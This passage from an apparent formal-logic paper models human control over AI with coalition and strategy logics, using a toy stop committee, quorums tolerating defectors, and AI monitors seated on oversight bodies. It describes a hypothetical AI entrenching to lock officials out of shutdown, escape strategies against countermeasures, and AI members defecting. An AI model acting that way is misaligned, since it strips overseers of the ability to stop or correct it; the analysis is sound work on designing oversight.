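In terms of these formulas, a group loses control of φ when the system moves from a state in which the group can ensure φ to one in which it can't. The step from run to lockout is such a loss. By the two-way standard, so is the step from run to stopped, because nobody on the stop committee can restart the system. Calling this a loss seems harsh on officials who have just done what they meant to do, but it reflects a real drawback of a shutdown that people can't undo. Adding a restart button would remove that drawback.

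The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". To express "outside anyone's control" in a formula, it is enough to say that the largest group of humans lacks control, since no smaller group inside it can do more. In the stop committee, the largest group is H, so the formula is ¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped.

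If ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped is false, the officials also have no guaranteed way to regain control. If they had a strategy for getting back to a state from which they could stop the system, they could follow it and then stop the system, which would make the formula true. They may still regain control through luck or someone else's choice. If the AI could end the lockout whenever it liked, for example, the officials would have lost control, but not for good. Expressing permanent loss requires the stronger formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G not ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped, which means that on no path will the officials ever have the ability again. This formula is true in lockout as the model stands, but would be false if the AI could end the lockout. "No clear path" to regaining control could mean either that the officials have no guaranteed way back or that they have no way back at all, and a policymaker may want to treat the two cases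 differently.

With X in place of F, recovery becomes ordinary. Officials whose buttons are out of service for one round can't stop the system in the next step but can in the one after. Whether this counts as a loss of control depends on how much harm the AI could do in the meantime.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* distinguishes a quick takeover from an accumulative loss, in which weaknesses build up until people lose control at some trigger point. A single formula is either true or false, so it can show only the trigger point. Evaluating the formula for many coalitions also shows the build-up. At first, four groups of officials can stop the system: the three pairs and the full committee. If official 3's button fails, only two groups can, officials 1 and 2 and the full committee. If official 2's button fails as well, no group can. The number of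 capable groups falls with each failure, but ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped becomes false only after the second. Chin and colleagues likewise hold that people have control at different levels and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. After the first failure, for example, officials 1 and 3 have lost control as a pair, but the full committee still has it.

The same survey mentions Aguirre's idea of control inversion, in which the AI comes to control its controllers. Lockout is not an inversion, because the AI has only one move there and so has no two-way control over anything.

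### Whether the committee can bind itself

The meaning of a nested formula depends on whether a strategy is a plan or a commitment. To evaluate ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩X stopped, one first picks a strategy for the outer ⟨⟨H⟩⟩, which determines the states the system can pass through. In ATL, the officials can choose again from all their moves in each of those states, as if they had never adopted the strategy. Ågotnes and colleagues call such strategies revocable. The agents intend to carry them out but remain free to change their minds.

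In ATL, the formula ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩G(run and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X stopped) is true in the state run. Everyone can agree that the officials will wait and the AI will comply forever, and the officials could still press at every moment. If the agreement were binding, the officials couldn't press, and the formula would be false.

Ågotnes and colleagues define a version of ATL with irrevocable strategies to capture the binding case. When a coalition adopts a strategy, every move that the strategy rules out is deleted from the model, and the rest of the formula is evaluated in what remains. The formula no longer holds for the agent who could always stay able to take the resource by never taking it, because committing never to take it leaves her unable to do so. Members of a committed coalition have no choices left, so any later claim about what they can do reduces to what the uncommitted agents can do. If officials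 1 and 2 bind themselves to wait, the committee can do only what official 3 can do, and official 3 can't stop anything alone.

Commitment also makes memory important, which it isn't in ordinary ATL. An official bound to a rule that depends only on the current state must do the same thing every time the system is in run. A committee that wants to bind itself to a trial period followed by a shutdown needs either a clock in the model or a rule that depends on how long the system has been running, such as "let it run for one more round, then stop it".

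A parliament that can repeal any of its laws is closer to the revocable reading, since each new parliament has the full powers of the old one. But the outer ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ guarantees its result only if the officials keep following the strategy that makes the formula true, and a parliament that can't bind its successors can't promise that. The modeller can either treat future officials as separate agents, outside the coalition unless there is reason to count on them, or require ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped, which doesn't depend on what any of them do.

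The irrevocable reading suits a body that can bind itself in advance, for instance by wiring the alarm directly to the stop switch. This protects the plan from later officials who are negligent or have been persuaded by the AI, but it also removes their discretion. A committee with an automatic shutdown can guarantee that it avoids lockout, but it no longer has two-way control when the alarm sounds, and a false alarm will also stop the system. Ågotnes and colleagues mention but do not develop a middle option in which agents stay committed only until they reach their goal.

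Many institutions work by rules that stay in force until someone repeals them. The logic that Laroussinie and Markey (2014) study in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts* suits these rules better. They call quantification in ATL "forgetful". In their logic, a context records the strategies that agents have adopted, and the agents keep following them while the rest of the formula is evaluated. A new strategy for the same agents replaces the old one, as *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts* (2025) also explains. A separate operator deletes a strategy and frees the agents from it. So a committee can amend its own rules while everyone else's stay in place.

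With contexts, a formula can express delegation. Suppose official 1 adopts the rule "press" and official 3 the rule "wait". Official 2 then has the casting vote, so the system stops if 2 presses and doesn't if 2 waits. It is therefore true that officials 1 and 3 have a joint strategy under which official 2 can ensure that the system stops and can also ensure that it doesn't. The corresponding formula is false in ATL, because the rules of 1 and 3 no longer apply when official 2's ability is evaluated, and official 2 alone can guarantee neither result.

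Laroussinie and Markey give the example of a server that shares a resource among clients. The server needs one policy under which no two clients ever use the resource at once and each client has a way of eventually getting it. The same formula could specify a regulator's standing policy for several agencies that share an emergency shutdown team. The formula combines cooperation between the server and each client with possible rivalry among the clients, which ATL can't do within a single policy.

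In *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, Huang and van der Meyden (2014) instead make each agent's current strategy part of the state. One language can then express both the revocable and the irrevocable reading, and its formulas can include whether a rule is in force as a fact about the world.

### Giving strategies names

The operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ both quantifies existentially over strategies and assigns them to the members of A. Strategy logic separates these two steps by using variables for strategies. *Strategy logic* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, 2010) introduced it for two-player games, and *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) extended it to any number of agents who move at the same time.

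In their version, ∃x means "there is a strategy x" and ∀x means "for every strategy x". A binding (a, x) gives strategy x to agent a. The rest of the formula uses the ordinary temporal operators. The claim that officials 1 and 2 can stop the system, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F stopped in ATL, becomes

∃x ∃y ∀z ∀w (1, x)(2, y)(3, z)(AI, w) F stopped.

In words: there are strategies for officials 1 and 2 such that, whatever strategies official 3 and the AI follow, the system eventually stops. Every ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ hides a prefix of this form, with "there is" for the coalition followed by "for every" for the rest. In strategy logic the order is free, and the channel-guessing game shows how much depends on it:

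∃x ∀y (human, x)(AI, y) X contained

∀y ∃x (human, x)(AI, y) X contained

The formula that starts with ∃x means that one human strategy works against every AI strategy. It is equivalent to ⟨⟨human⟩⟩X contained, so it is false. The formula that starts with ∀y means that for every AI strategy, some human strategy works. It is true because the human strategy may vary with the AI's. The ∃∀ claim always implies the ∀∃ claim, because a human strategy that works against every AI strategy can be used in response to each one. The game is a counterexample to the reverse implication.

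Evidence for the weaker claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the stronger one. Suppose a developer finds a countermeasure for every escape method its testers think of. At best, this supports the claim that for every AI strategy some human strategy works. To have control, the overseers also need either to know the AI's strategy before they choose their own, or to have a single set of countermeasures that works against every AI strategy.

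Even knowing the AI's move in the current round may not be enough. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026) point out in *A Look Back at Strategy Logic* that a strategy may exist according to the logic but depend on the other players' strategies in ways nobody could act on. For example, a player's move now may depend on what an opponent will choose later. Mogavero and colleagues identify a fragment without this problem, in which each formula has a single goal and a strategy needs to respond only to what the others' strategies prescribe in the situation that has actually arisen. The two channel-guessing formulas belong to this fragment, but a claim that combines several goals may not.

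Chatterjee and colleagues have a more basic objection to reading much into the order of quantifiers when players move simultaneously. They argue that strategies without randomness miss the essence of such games. If the human blocks a channel at random, the AI stays contained with probability one half whichever channel it tries. Against an AI that also chooses at random, the human couldn't guarantee more than that even by knowing in advance how likely the AI is to try each channel. The two formulas therefore differ in whether the human can be certain of containment, and that difference remains for overseers who need certainty.

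*First-Order Coalition Logic* (Catta, Galimullin and Murano, 2025) applies the same idea to single moves and uses a longer prefix, ∀∃∀, in a formula for security games. The formula is true when, for every action of the defender, the attacker has a counter-action that wins whatever the environment does. This fits an overseer who publishes an inspection schedule that the AI can read. ATL has no operator with this pattern, because it gives every group outside the coalition the same role.

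Strategy logic can also assign one strategy to several agents. Catta and colleagues compare two games in which two agents can reach a goal together but neither can reach it alone, so coalition logic can't distinguish the games. In the first game, the agents succeed when both take the same action, while in the second they can succeed only by taking different actions. Two officials who follow the same page of the same manual, or two copies of one AI model, would succeed only in the first game. A shared strategy also works for the stop committee, since all its members can follow the rule "press".

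A strategy logic formula can replace one agent's strategy partway through while keeping the others unchanged, which would describe an update to the AI while the officials' orders stay the same. Strategy logic can also express equilibria, where no agent gains by being the only one to change strategy. Checking its formulas can take far more computation than checking ATL formulas.

For oversight, the most useful addition may be that one strategy can serve two goals in the same formula. In ATL, "the officials can prevent a lockout" and "the officials can leave the system running if the AI behaves" may both be true because of two different strategies, and a committee can follow only one. In strategy logic one can ask for a single rule that does both:

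∃x [ ∀y (1, x)(2, x)(3, x)(AI, y) G not lockout and ∃y (1, x)(2, x)(3, x)(AI, y) G run ].

The formula is false in the original stop committee. Any rule that prevents lockout against every AI strategy stops the system in the first round, so no AI strategy can keep the system running under that rule. With the alarm in place, the formula is true, as shown by the rule "wait while the system runs, press when the alarm sounds".

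## Choosing the coalition: humanity, a government, a committee

Whether ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F stopped is true can depend on which group A is, even when the AI system and its switch stay the same. In the stop committee, the formula is false for official 1 alone and true for officials 1 and 2 together. Outside toy models, A might be a safety board, a government or all of humanity, and people who say "we can still turn it off" rarely say which they mean.

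### The largest group makes the weakest claim

A larger group can do anything that a smaller group within it can do, so if any group of people can stop this system, all of humanity can. But the claim that all of humanity can stop it doesn't imply that any particular smaller group can, and it can be true even if no existing group could stop the system.

Suppose an AI system runs in data centres in forty countries. In each round, every government either cuts the power to the centres on its territory or waits, and if even one government waits, the surviving copies restore the rest. The forty governments have a joint strategy for shutting the system down, which is to cut the power in the same round, but no group of thirty-nine has one. The formula for being able to shut the system down is true of the forty even if they share no treaty and have never discussed the matter. It is therefore also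 true of humanity, which includes them.

For inability, the principle runs the other way. As *A Logic of Inability* proves, if a coalition can't ensure φ, no smaller coalition inside it can. "Humanity can't stop this system" is therefore a very strong claim, which covers every government and committee at once. "The safety board can't stop it" leaves open whether the board and a ministry could stop it together. Someone who wants to reassure the public should name the smallest group that can act, and someone who wants to raise the alarm should name the largest group that can't. (All this takes for granted that members know enough to play their parts. Once they have to work out which parts fit together, extra members can make a group less able.)

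### Individuals, organised groups and humanity

Chin and colleagues distinguish three scales of human control: the individual, the coordinated group and humanity. An individual sets goals and acts on them within a single mind. A coordinated group consists of individuals or smaller groups, and can range from a small firm to a state or the international system. Humanity differs from a coordinated group in kind as well as size, because no person or body has authority over all of it, it has no stated aims, and nobody designed a control loop for it (their term for the cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening). Its goals emerge from billions of people and many institutions, through culture and markets.

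ATL doesn't represent these differences. A coalition formula is true if a suitable joint strategy exists, as if one planner chose everybody's moves. A company's board can act somewhat like that planner, but nobody can do so for humanity. Chin and colleagues suggest that the United Nations acted on humanity's behalf when it set the Millennium Development Goals, and they also mention treaties such as the Kyoto Protocol. But the United Nations and the parties to a treaty are coordinated groups with members and voting rules. A modeller who means these groups should include their members and rules in the model and test what they can do, instead of naming humanity as the coalition.

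They also argue that humanity can lose control gradually, through many local decisions to delegate that are often sensible. In the forty-country example, which is an extreme case, if one government hands its power switch to an automated grid manager that it can't override, the claim about all forty governments becomes false, and the other thirty-nine may not notice.

### Can a crowd be able to do anything?

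Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether an unorganised collection of people can have duties. Much of the argument is about ability, because most of them accept that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Virginia Held started the debate with *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). In her example, strangers in a subway car watch one passenger attack another. Together they could overpower the attacker at little risk, and any reasonable person would see that they should. Held concludes that if they do nothing, they are responsible as a collection. When the right action isn't obvious, she thinks they may be responsible only for failing to organise themselves into a group that could decide.

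Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter condition in *Group Agency* (2011). On their view, only agents can bear responsibility, and a group is an agent only if it forms reasonably consistent beliefs and aims and acts on them. A group needs procedures to do this, because it can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose, for example, that the officials on the stop committee vote on three questions.

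| | Is the system dangerous? | If it is dangerous, should we stop it? | Should we stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Official 2 | yes | no | no |
| Official 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each official's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of three claims that can't all be true: the system is dangerous, the officials should stop it if it is dangerous, and they shouldn't stop it. Throughout, ⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩F stopped is true, meaning that the three officials have a joint strategy that guarantees the system is eventually stopped.

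Stephanie Collins, in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), argues that a duty needs a bearer that can weigh moral reasons when it decides. The passengers have no shared procedure for deciding, so they have no duty as a collection. But each of them has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act, for example by calling out to the others. Holly Lawford-Smith, in *What 'We'?* (2015), also thinks it is a mistake to assign obligations to uncoordinated groups, and that doing so is unhelpful because it doesn't tell people what morality requires of them.

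Felix Pinkert and Anne Schwenkenbecher reply that several people can hold an obligation together without any further agent to bear it, just as several people can carry a piano that none of them could carry alone. In *What We Together Can (Be Required to) Do* (2014), Pinkert ties joint requirements to what people are able to do together, whether or not they already form a group agent. Schwenkenbecher's *Getting Our Act Together* (2021) describes how joint obligations can guide an individual, who can ask "what should we do?", find the best joint option and work out her own part in it. A defender of this view can also ask Collins why a passenger should call out to the others, unless the passengers together ought to stop the attack. Collins can answer that the victim's life is reason enough, and add that the passengers, unlike eight billion people, see one another and the task.

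Under the ATL operator, the passengers are able as soon as a joint strategy exists, even if the strategy is far from obvious. This is a weaker requirement than anyone in the dispute sets. The temporal operator F also hides the step that the philosophers disagree about. If people who can't act now could found an assembly that could, then ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped is already true, because founding the assembly can be the first step of a strategy. A modeller can make this step explicit by adding a fact, "organised", to the states and checking whether ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X stopped is true only where the people are organised. The time spent organising then counts against any deadline the AI system imposes.

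Collins's standard seems better for claims about control, whether or not it is right about duties. A true formula about a crowd gives its members a reason to organise, but until they do, no one can decide to use the crowd's strategy.

### "Any two of three"

Institutions rarely give a power to one fixed set of people. The stop committee's charter would let any two officials stop the system, rather than naming officials 1 and 2, so the sufficient coalitions are the three pairs and the full committee. In ATL, this takes one formula for each pair, joined by "and". For a board of fifteen on which any eight can act, it takes 6,435 formulas.

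In *Quantified Coalition Logic*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge replace the named coalition with a property P of coalitions. ⟨P⟩φ means that some coalition with property P can ensure φ, and [P]φ means that every such coalition can. P can concern a coalition's size or its members. The language expresses nothing that coalition logic can't, but some of its formulas are exponentially shorter than their coalition logic equivalents.

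The claim "two officials can stop the system" in a safety case could mean that some pair of officials can stop it or that every pair can. If official 3's button breaks, some pair still can, but not every pair. The property P has to be "at least two members, all of them officials". If P were only "at least two members", it would include the coalition of official 1 and the AI, which can't stop the system even when all the buttons work.

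The same language can define a veto player for φ as an agent without whom no coalition can ensure φ. The stop committee has no veto player for stopping, because any two of its three officials can ensure it without the third. In the forty-country example, every government is a veto player. If no coalition can ensure φ, every agent is trivially a veto player, so Ågotnes and colleagues also define a strong veto player, who must also belong to at least one coalition that can ensure φ.

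In *Coalition Alternating-time Temporal Logic*, Catta, Ferrando and Malvone add similar quantifiers to ATL. Their operators express that a goal can be ensured by some coalition of at most n agents, of at least n agents, or of one that includes certain agents and excludes others. The "at least n" operator is uninformative, because some coalition of at least n agents can ensure φ exactly when all agents together, including the AI, can. Upper limits and exclusions are more useful. In the stop committee, no coalition of at most one agent can stop the system but some coalition of at most two can, so the smallest coalition that can stop it has two agents. Catta, Ferrando and Malvone have also extended a model checker so that a user can set such limits and get a list of the coalitions that succeed, which suits a regulator who doesn't yet know whom to put on a committee.

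A formula of first-order coalition logic doesn't have to name the coalition, because the quantifier in front of each agent's move shows whether that agent is a member.

### How large a committee has to be

Suppose a committee has n members, q of whom must press a button together to stop the system, and up to f of whom may defect. A defector may refuse to press when the committee should stop the system, or press when it shouldn't. Nobody knows in advance who the defectors are.

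The remaining n − f members can act without the defectors if q ≤ n − f. The defectors can't act on their own if q > f. Both conditions can hold only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, which means that

n ≥ 2f + 1.

| Members (n) | Possible defectors (f) | Quorums (q) that work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 2 | none |
| 5 | 1 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |

The stop committee is the smallest that can tolerate a defector. A bribed official could shut down a system that a hospital depends on if the quorum were one, or keep a dangerous system running if it were three.

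Absent members do less damage than defectors because they can't press at the wrong time. If s members may be absent in addition to the f defectors, the conditions become q ≤ n − f − s and q > f, so n ≥ 2f + s + 1. With one defector and one absentee, the committee needs four members and a quorum of two.

A committee that issues written orders needs more members. Suppose any two of three officials can issue an order by signing it. If official 2 is a defector who signs anything, officials 1 and 2 can sign "stop" while officials 2 and 3 sign "resume", and the operators receive two valid but contradictory orders. In a committee of n members, two quorums of size q share at least 2q − n members. To guarantee that at least one shared member is honest and won't sign both orders, 2q − n must be greater than f, the number of defectors. Since q is at most n − f, this is possible only if n ≥ 3f + 1. To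 tolerate one defector, the committee needs four members and a quorum of three.

The arithmetic is only as reliable as the estimate of f, which is hard to make when members fail for the same reason. Chin and colleagues attribute humanity's past resilience to the variety of its parts, which tended not to fail in the same way. They warn that AI may reduce this variety, and cite a figure that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services businesses used through APIs in 2025. If all three officials rely on the same AI-written summary of what the system is doing, one misleading summary could make all of them wait, in which case f is 3 and no quorum helps.

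### When the members change

A committee can continue to exist after its members change. *Dynamic Coalition Logic* (Galimullin and Ågotnes) gives the example of a company whose board consists of Alice, Bob and Carol. A smart contract (a program on a blockchain) enforces majority rule for financial decisions. Bob loses his right to decide after making suspicious transactions, and an employee called Ellen gains it. "Alice and Bob can approve a payment" is then no longer true, but "Any two board members can approve a payment" still is.

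A specification of lasting control should therefore usually name roles instead of people. *Higher-Order Coalition Logic*, by Boella, Gabbay and colleagues, introduces an operator that does this by referring to the coalition of all agents who satisfy a description, such as "is on the board". If board membership can vary between states, the same formula picks out Bob at one time and Ellen at another.

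Dynamic coalition logic adds operators that change the model, so that a formula can describe what a group could do after an update. These operators grant or revoke only dictatorial powers, which are actions that determine the next state whatever everyone else does. They can't take away Bob's vote on the board, because no single member has a dictatorial power when a majority decides. The later logic in *I Would If I Could* grants and revokes ordinary actions, so it fits the example better.

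### Rules in the wiring and rules on paper

A concurrent game structure can represent an institution's rules only through the moves available to agents and the results of those moves. If a move is in the model, an agent can make it. This works well for rules that no one can break. For example, the stop committee's switch counts presses, and no official can make one press count as two. It works less well for rules that exist only on paper, because people can break them.

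*Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) treats a rule as a set of forbidden transitions. To check whether a goal holds when everyone complies, one deletes these transitions from the model. If only some agents comply, one deletes only the forbidden transitions those agents would cause. A coalition is sufficient if its compliance guarantees the goal whether or not anyone else complies. It is necessary if the goal can't hold unless all its members comply.

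In their example, four people share one printer, two scanners and three PCs, and they take turns to pick things up or put them down. Person a needs the printer and a PC, b the printer and a scanner, c a scanner and a PC, and d only a scanner. The rule is that anyone who has everything they need at once must give it all up on their next turn, and the goal is that everyone keeps getting what they need. Both a and b have to comply, since either could otherwise keep the only printer forever. That isn't enough, because c and d could each keep a scanner, and b would never get one. The goal is met if everyone in {a, b, c} or everyone in {a, b, d} complies. So the rule still works with one defector if that person is c or d, but not if it is a or b. A count of defectors, like f in the quorum arithmetic, can't capture this difference because it doesn't show which members defect.

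Extra compliance can even do harm when the goal is to keep something possible. In the same example, it is possible that b never gets everything b needs if only b complies, but not if a, b and c all comply. Nobody would want to preserve that possibility, but an institution may well want to keep some other option open, and universal obedience to a badly written rule could close it.

In modelling control over AI, the danger is writing a rule that exists only on paper into the transition function. Suppose the law forbids the AI in the stop committee to entrench. If the modeller deletes that move, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped becomes true, just as if engineers had removed the power to entrench, but the real AI can still entrench. The opposite mistake is to model a committee as needing two presses when any single press stops the system and only the manual requires a second. The model would then not show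 that one official can shut the system down.

A cautious modeller would restrict the coalition to lawful moves and let everyone else make any move they physically can, lawful or not. If the formula is still true, the coalition can keep control lawfully even when others break the law. If it is true only when the coalition may also make unlawful moves, the coalition's control depends on its willingness to break the law, which a government should want to know before an emergency.

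A marketing scandal that Chin and colleagues describe shows how an approval rule can exist only on paper. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with an AI-generated slogan that many people read as mocking the country's democracy movement. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process. Some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. A model with seven approvers, each able to block a slogan, would have shown the company in control because it would have left out the transition in which a slogan is added without approval.

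Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that an institution monitor behaviour and assess what kind of disobedience it has found before choosing a response. The institution sanctions some disobedience but also treats it as a sign that the rule needs reform. It sanctions trolls without giving them a say in the reform. An official who openly refuses to follow a bad stop procedure and one who sells her vote take the same forbidden transition, so a model that records only transitions doesn't distinguish between them.

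### Upgrading a contract

Smart contracts suit coalition logic well because the program enforces the rules. In *Coalition Logic for Modelling and Verification of Smart Contract Upgrades*, Galimullin and Ågotnes study an atomic swap, which lets Alice and Bob exchange assets without trusting each other. Once both have deposited an asset with the contract, either can finalise the swap, and each receives the other's asset. An upgrade then lets either party cancel at any time before the swap is final, which returns the assets to their owners.

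Suppose Alice has deposited her asset and Bob hasn't. Before the upgrade, Bob can ensure that his asset is in the contract in the next step. After it, he can't, because Alice may cancel at the same moment. Bob has lost this ability even though the upgrade gave him an extra move and removed none. Alice can now get her asset back if Bob never deposits his. But once both assets are in the contract, neither party can force the exchange, as either could before the upgrade. A reviewer who read only the list of new features would see that both parties had gained a right to cancel and might conclude that both had become more powerful.

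Old versions of a contract may stay available on the blockchain after an upgrade. *Coalition Logic for Specification and Verification of Smart Contract Upgrades* (2022) therefore adds an operator that looks back from a model to the previous version, so that a formula can express that something is true now and was false before. AI developers have a similar problem when they patch a model after other people have copied its earlier weights. A claim about control has to cover the old version as well as the patched one, even though the patched one may be easy to stop.

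Aga (2023) extended a model checker so that it can apply such upgrades to a contract before checking it. It is unclear how much the strategic operators add for contracts this simple. Galimullin and Ågotnes adapted their version of the swap from van der Meyden, who finds logics of strategy useful for thinking about such contracts but concludes that ordinary temporal logic is enough to verify his examples.

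The formulas describe what Alice and Bob can do after the upgrade, but not who can impose it, because the upgrade is not a move in the game. That omission could be serious for an institution that oversees AI. If a ministry can rewire the stop committee's switch to require three presses, official 1 and official 2 can stop the system only as long as the ministry leaves the switch alone. The ministry therefore belongs in the model as an agent, with rewiring as one of its moves.

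### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Whoever uses such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest.

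With exactly two verifiers, n and q are both 2. One careless or corrupt verifier can't approve a match alone, since q > 1. But one verifier can also block every match, and a committee of two fails the test n ≥ 2f + 1. This is probably still the right design for this purpose, because a false match harms a wrongly accused person more than a missed match harms most users of the system. The rule therefore accepts some missed matches in order to prevent false ones.

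Each verifier has less power when there are more of them. The Act requires two confirmations but doesn't make a refusal final. If an organisation has ten qualified verifiers and can keep asking until two agree, a single verifier can no longer block a match, because nine of the ten would have to refuse. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to decide whether the coalition with the veto is either of the two people assigned to the match or any nine of the ten verifiers on staff.

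The rule also depends partly on software and partly on written procedure. A developer can build software that issues no alert until two people have confirmed the match, but by then both have seen it, and the software doesn't stop either of them from acting on it alone. The formula "no single person can cause action on a match" is true if the model contains only what the software does, and false if it includes what a person can do after seeing the match.

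### AI systems inside the institution

So far the AI has been outside the coalition, as the system to be controlled. But many institutions now use AI systems in their own work, including oversight, so a modeller has to decide whether those systems belong in the coalition. Suppose an AI monitor takes official 3's seat on the stop committee and gets its own button.

| Where the modeller puts the monitor | Can official 1 stop the system without official 2? |
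|---|---|
| In the coalition | yes, together with the monitor |
| Outside the coalition | no |
| In the equipment, as a device that always presses | yes, alone |

If the monitor is in the coalition, it follows whatever strategy makes the formula true, so the proof depends on its cooperation. If it is modelled as equipment, it does exactly what the modeller wrote down, so the proof depends on that description being right. If it is outside the coalition, it may do anything. Claims about human control should place the monitor outside the coalition by default, because the reliability of AI systems is usually part of the dispute. Officials 1 and 2 still have control under this default, because they can stop the system whatever the monitor does.

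If every AI member counts as a possible defector and all the people are reliable, the quorum arithmetic allows at most f AI members, so a committee of three can have one and a committee of five can have two. With two AI members out of three, the remaining official couldn't stop the system alone, and the two AI members could stop it without her. Copies of one model are a particular risk, because whatever makes one defect may make all of them defect.

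An AI system can also act as a committee member without being listed as one. Chin and colleagues warn that people who are formally in charge often defer to flawed AI recommendations, especially under time pressure. If an official always does what an AI adviser recommends, a model that gives her a free choice between pressing and waiting overstates what the people on the committee can do. The model would be more accurate if it treated the adviser as the member.

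Leaving the AI out of the coalition may make the formula false, because the institution can no longer do its work without the AI's help. Klarna, a payments company, reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. Chin and colleagues conclude that organisations should give AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps, be ready to reduce or withdraw it, and keep a fallback for any work the systems take over. A safety board should therefore check, before each such step, that its human members could still stop the system without help from any AI tool they use.

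## What the members of the coalition know

A strategy can exist and still be of no use to an agent who doesn't know which strategy it is. *Constructive Knowledge* (Jamroga and Ågotnes, 2007) illustrates this with a robber standing in front of a safe that opens with the code 23087. If he types a wrong code, the vault door will close on him. He knows that some strategy opens the safe, since it must have a code. But he can't be sure of opening it, because he doesn't know which code is right.

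He still counts as able to open it, because a strategy in ATL can depend on facts that the agent can't observe. His strategy is to type 00000 if the code is 00000, 00001 if it is 00001, and so on. This wasn't a problem for the stop committee, because the officials could see the state of the system and only had to press a button.

### A stop code that is A or B

Suppose a keypad replaces the committee's buttons, and only official 2 holds it. The stop code is either A or B. The right code stops the system, and the wrong one causes a lockout. The model now has two running states, run-A and run-B, which differ only in which code is right. Assume for now that the AI can only comply, so nobody has to hurry.

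Official 2 hasn't seen the code, so she can't tell run-A from run-B. Two states are indistinguishable to an agent if, when the system is in one, the agent can't rule out that it is in the other. The agent must have the same moves in both, since otherwise the agent could tell them apart by which moves are available.

In plain ATL, ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X stopped is true in run-A and in run-B, because of the rule "enter A in run-A and B in run-B". Official 2 can't follow this rule because she can't tell run-A from run-B. A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in all situations the agent can't tell apart, so her uniform options for the next step are to enter A, enter B or wait.

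Requiring uniform strategies does not ensure that the coalition's members know which strategy will work. If the system is in run-A, "enter A" is a uniform strategy that works, even though official 2 has no reason to choose it over "enter B". Jamroga and Ågotnes point out the odd result that the robber gains a uniform strategy for opening the safe once the banker sets the code, although he has learned nothing. Before then he has none, since any number he plans to type may turn out wrong.

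We therefore need to distinguish three claims. In the table, s stands for a uniform strategy and q′ for any state that official 2 can't rule out.

| Claim | Order of quantifiers | Official 2 in run-A |
|---|---|---|
| Some strategy works | ∃s: s works from the actual state | true |
| She knows that some strategy works | ∀q′ ∃s: s works from q′ | true |
| She knows of a particular strategy that it works | ∃s ∀q′: s works from q′ | false |

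Philosophers call the knowledge in the middle row *de dicto* and the knowledge in the bottom row *de re*. In *Strategically Knowing How*, Fervari, Herzig and colleagues (2017) write the contrast as K∃x φ(x) against ∃x K φ(x), where K means "the agent knows that". The same change in quantifier order mattered in the channel-guessing game, but there the human did not know the AI's choice, while here official 2 does not know the state of the world.

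An agent can also have a working strategy without knowing that any strategy would work. Suppose official 2 knows the code but can't tell whether a lockout has already happened. If it hasn't, entering the code will work, but she can't be sure of that. She would presumably try it anyway and succeed. Her ignorance matters little here because a failed attempt leaves her no worse off, whereas a wrong guess between A and B destroys the ability she had.

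### Finding out, and knowing how

An agent can sometimes turn *de dicto* knowledge into *de re* knowledge by acting. In an example from Fervari and colleagues, a doctor wants to cure a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has an allergy. Without the allergy, pills are certain to work and surgery is not an option. With the allergy, pills may fail and surgery is certain to work. If the doctor can test for the allergy, then testing first and choosing the treatment that fits the result is one strategy that works in both cases. Without a test, the doctor knows that a cure exists but doesn't know how to cure the patient.

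Official 2 could likewise look up the code in a sealed file and then enter it. This works as long as the AI can only comply. If the AI can entrench, as in the original stop committee, it may do so during the round she spends opening the file, and she would then learn the code too late to use it.

Fervari and colleagues treat "knows how to achieve φ" as a single operator. It requires the agent to have a uniform strategy that always ends after finitely many steps in a situation where she knows that φ is true. This is stricter than the formula F stopped, which is satisfied even if the system stops without anyone noticing. If official 2's screen looks the same whether the system has stopped or is still running on another server, she doesn't know how to stop it in this sense, even if the code works.

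Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, give each of the three claims its own formula, for coalitions as well as individuals. In their example, a traveller stands at a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. She has a strategy for reaching prosperity and knows that she has one, but she doesn't know how to get there. In their logic, a coalition that doesn't know how to do something always knows that it doesn't, at least if its members pool their information. This overstates what real officials know, because the logic has no false beliefs and so can't describe someone who is certain of a code that a colleague changed last week.

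### Memory and point of view

Now suppose a wrong entry does nothing, so official 2 can try again. If she remembers her last attempt, she can enter A and then B. But the keypad looks the same after a failed attempt, so if her rule can depend only on what she sees at the moment, she will enter A forever.

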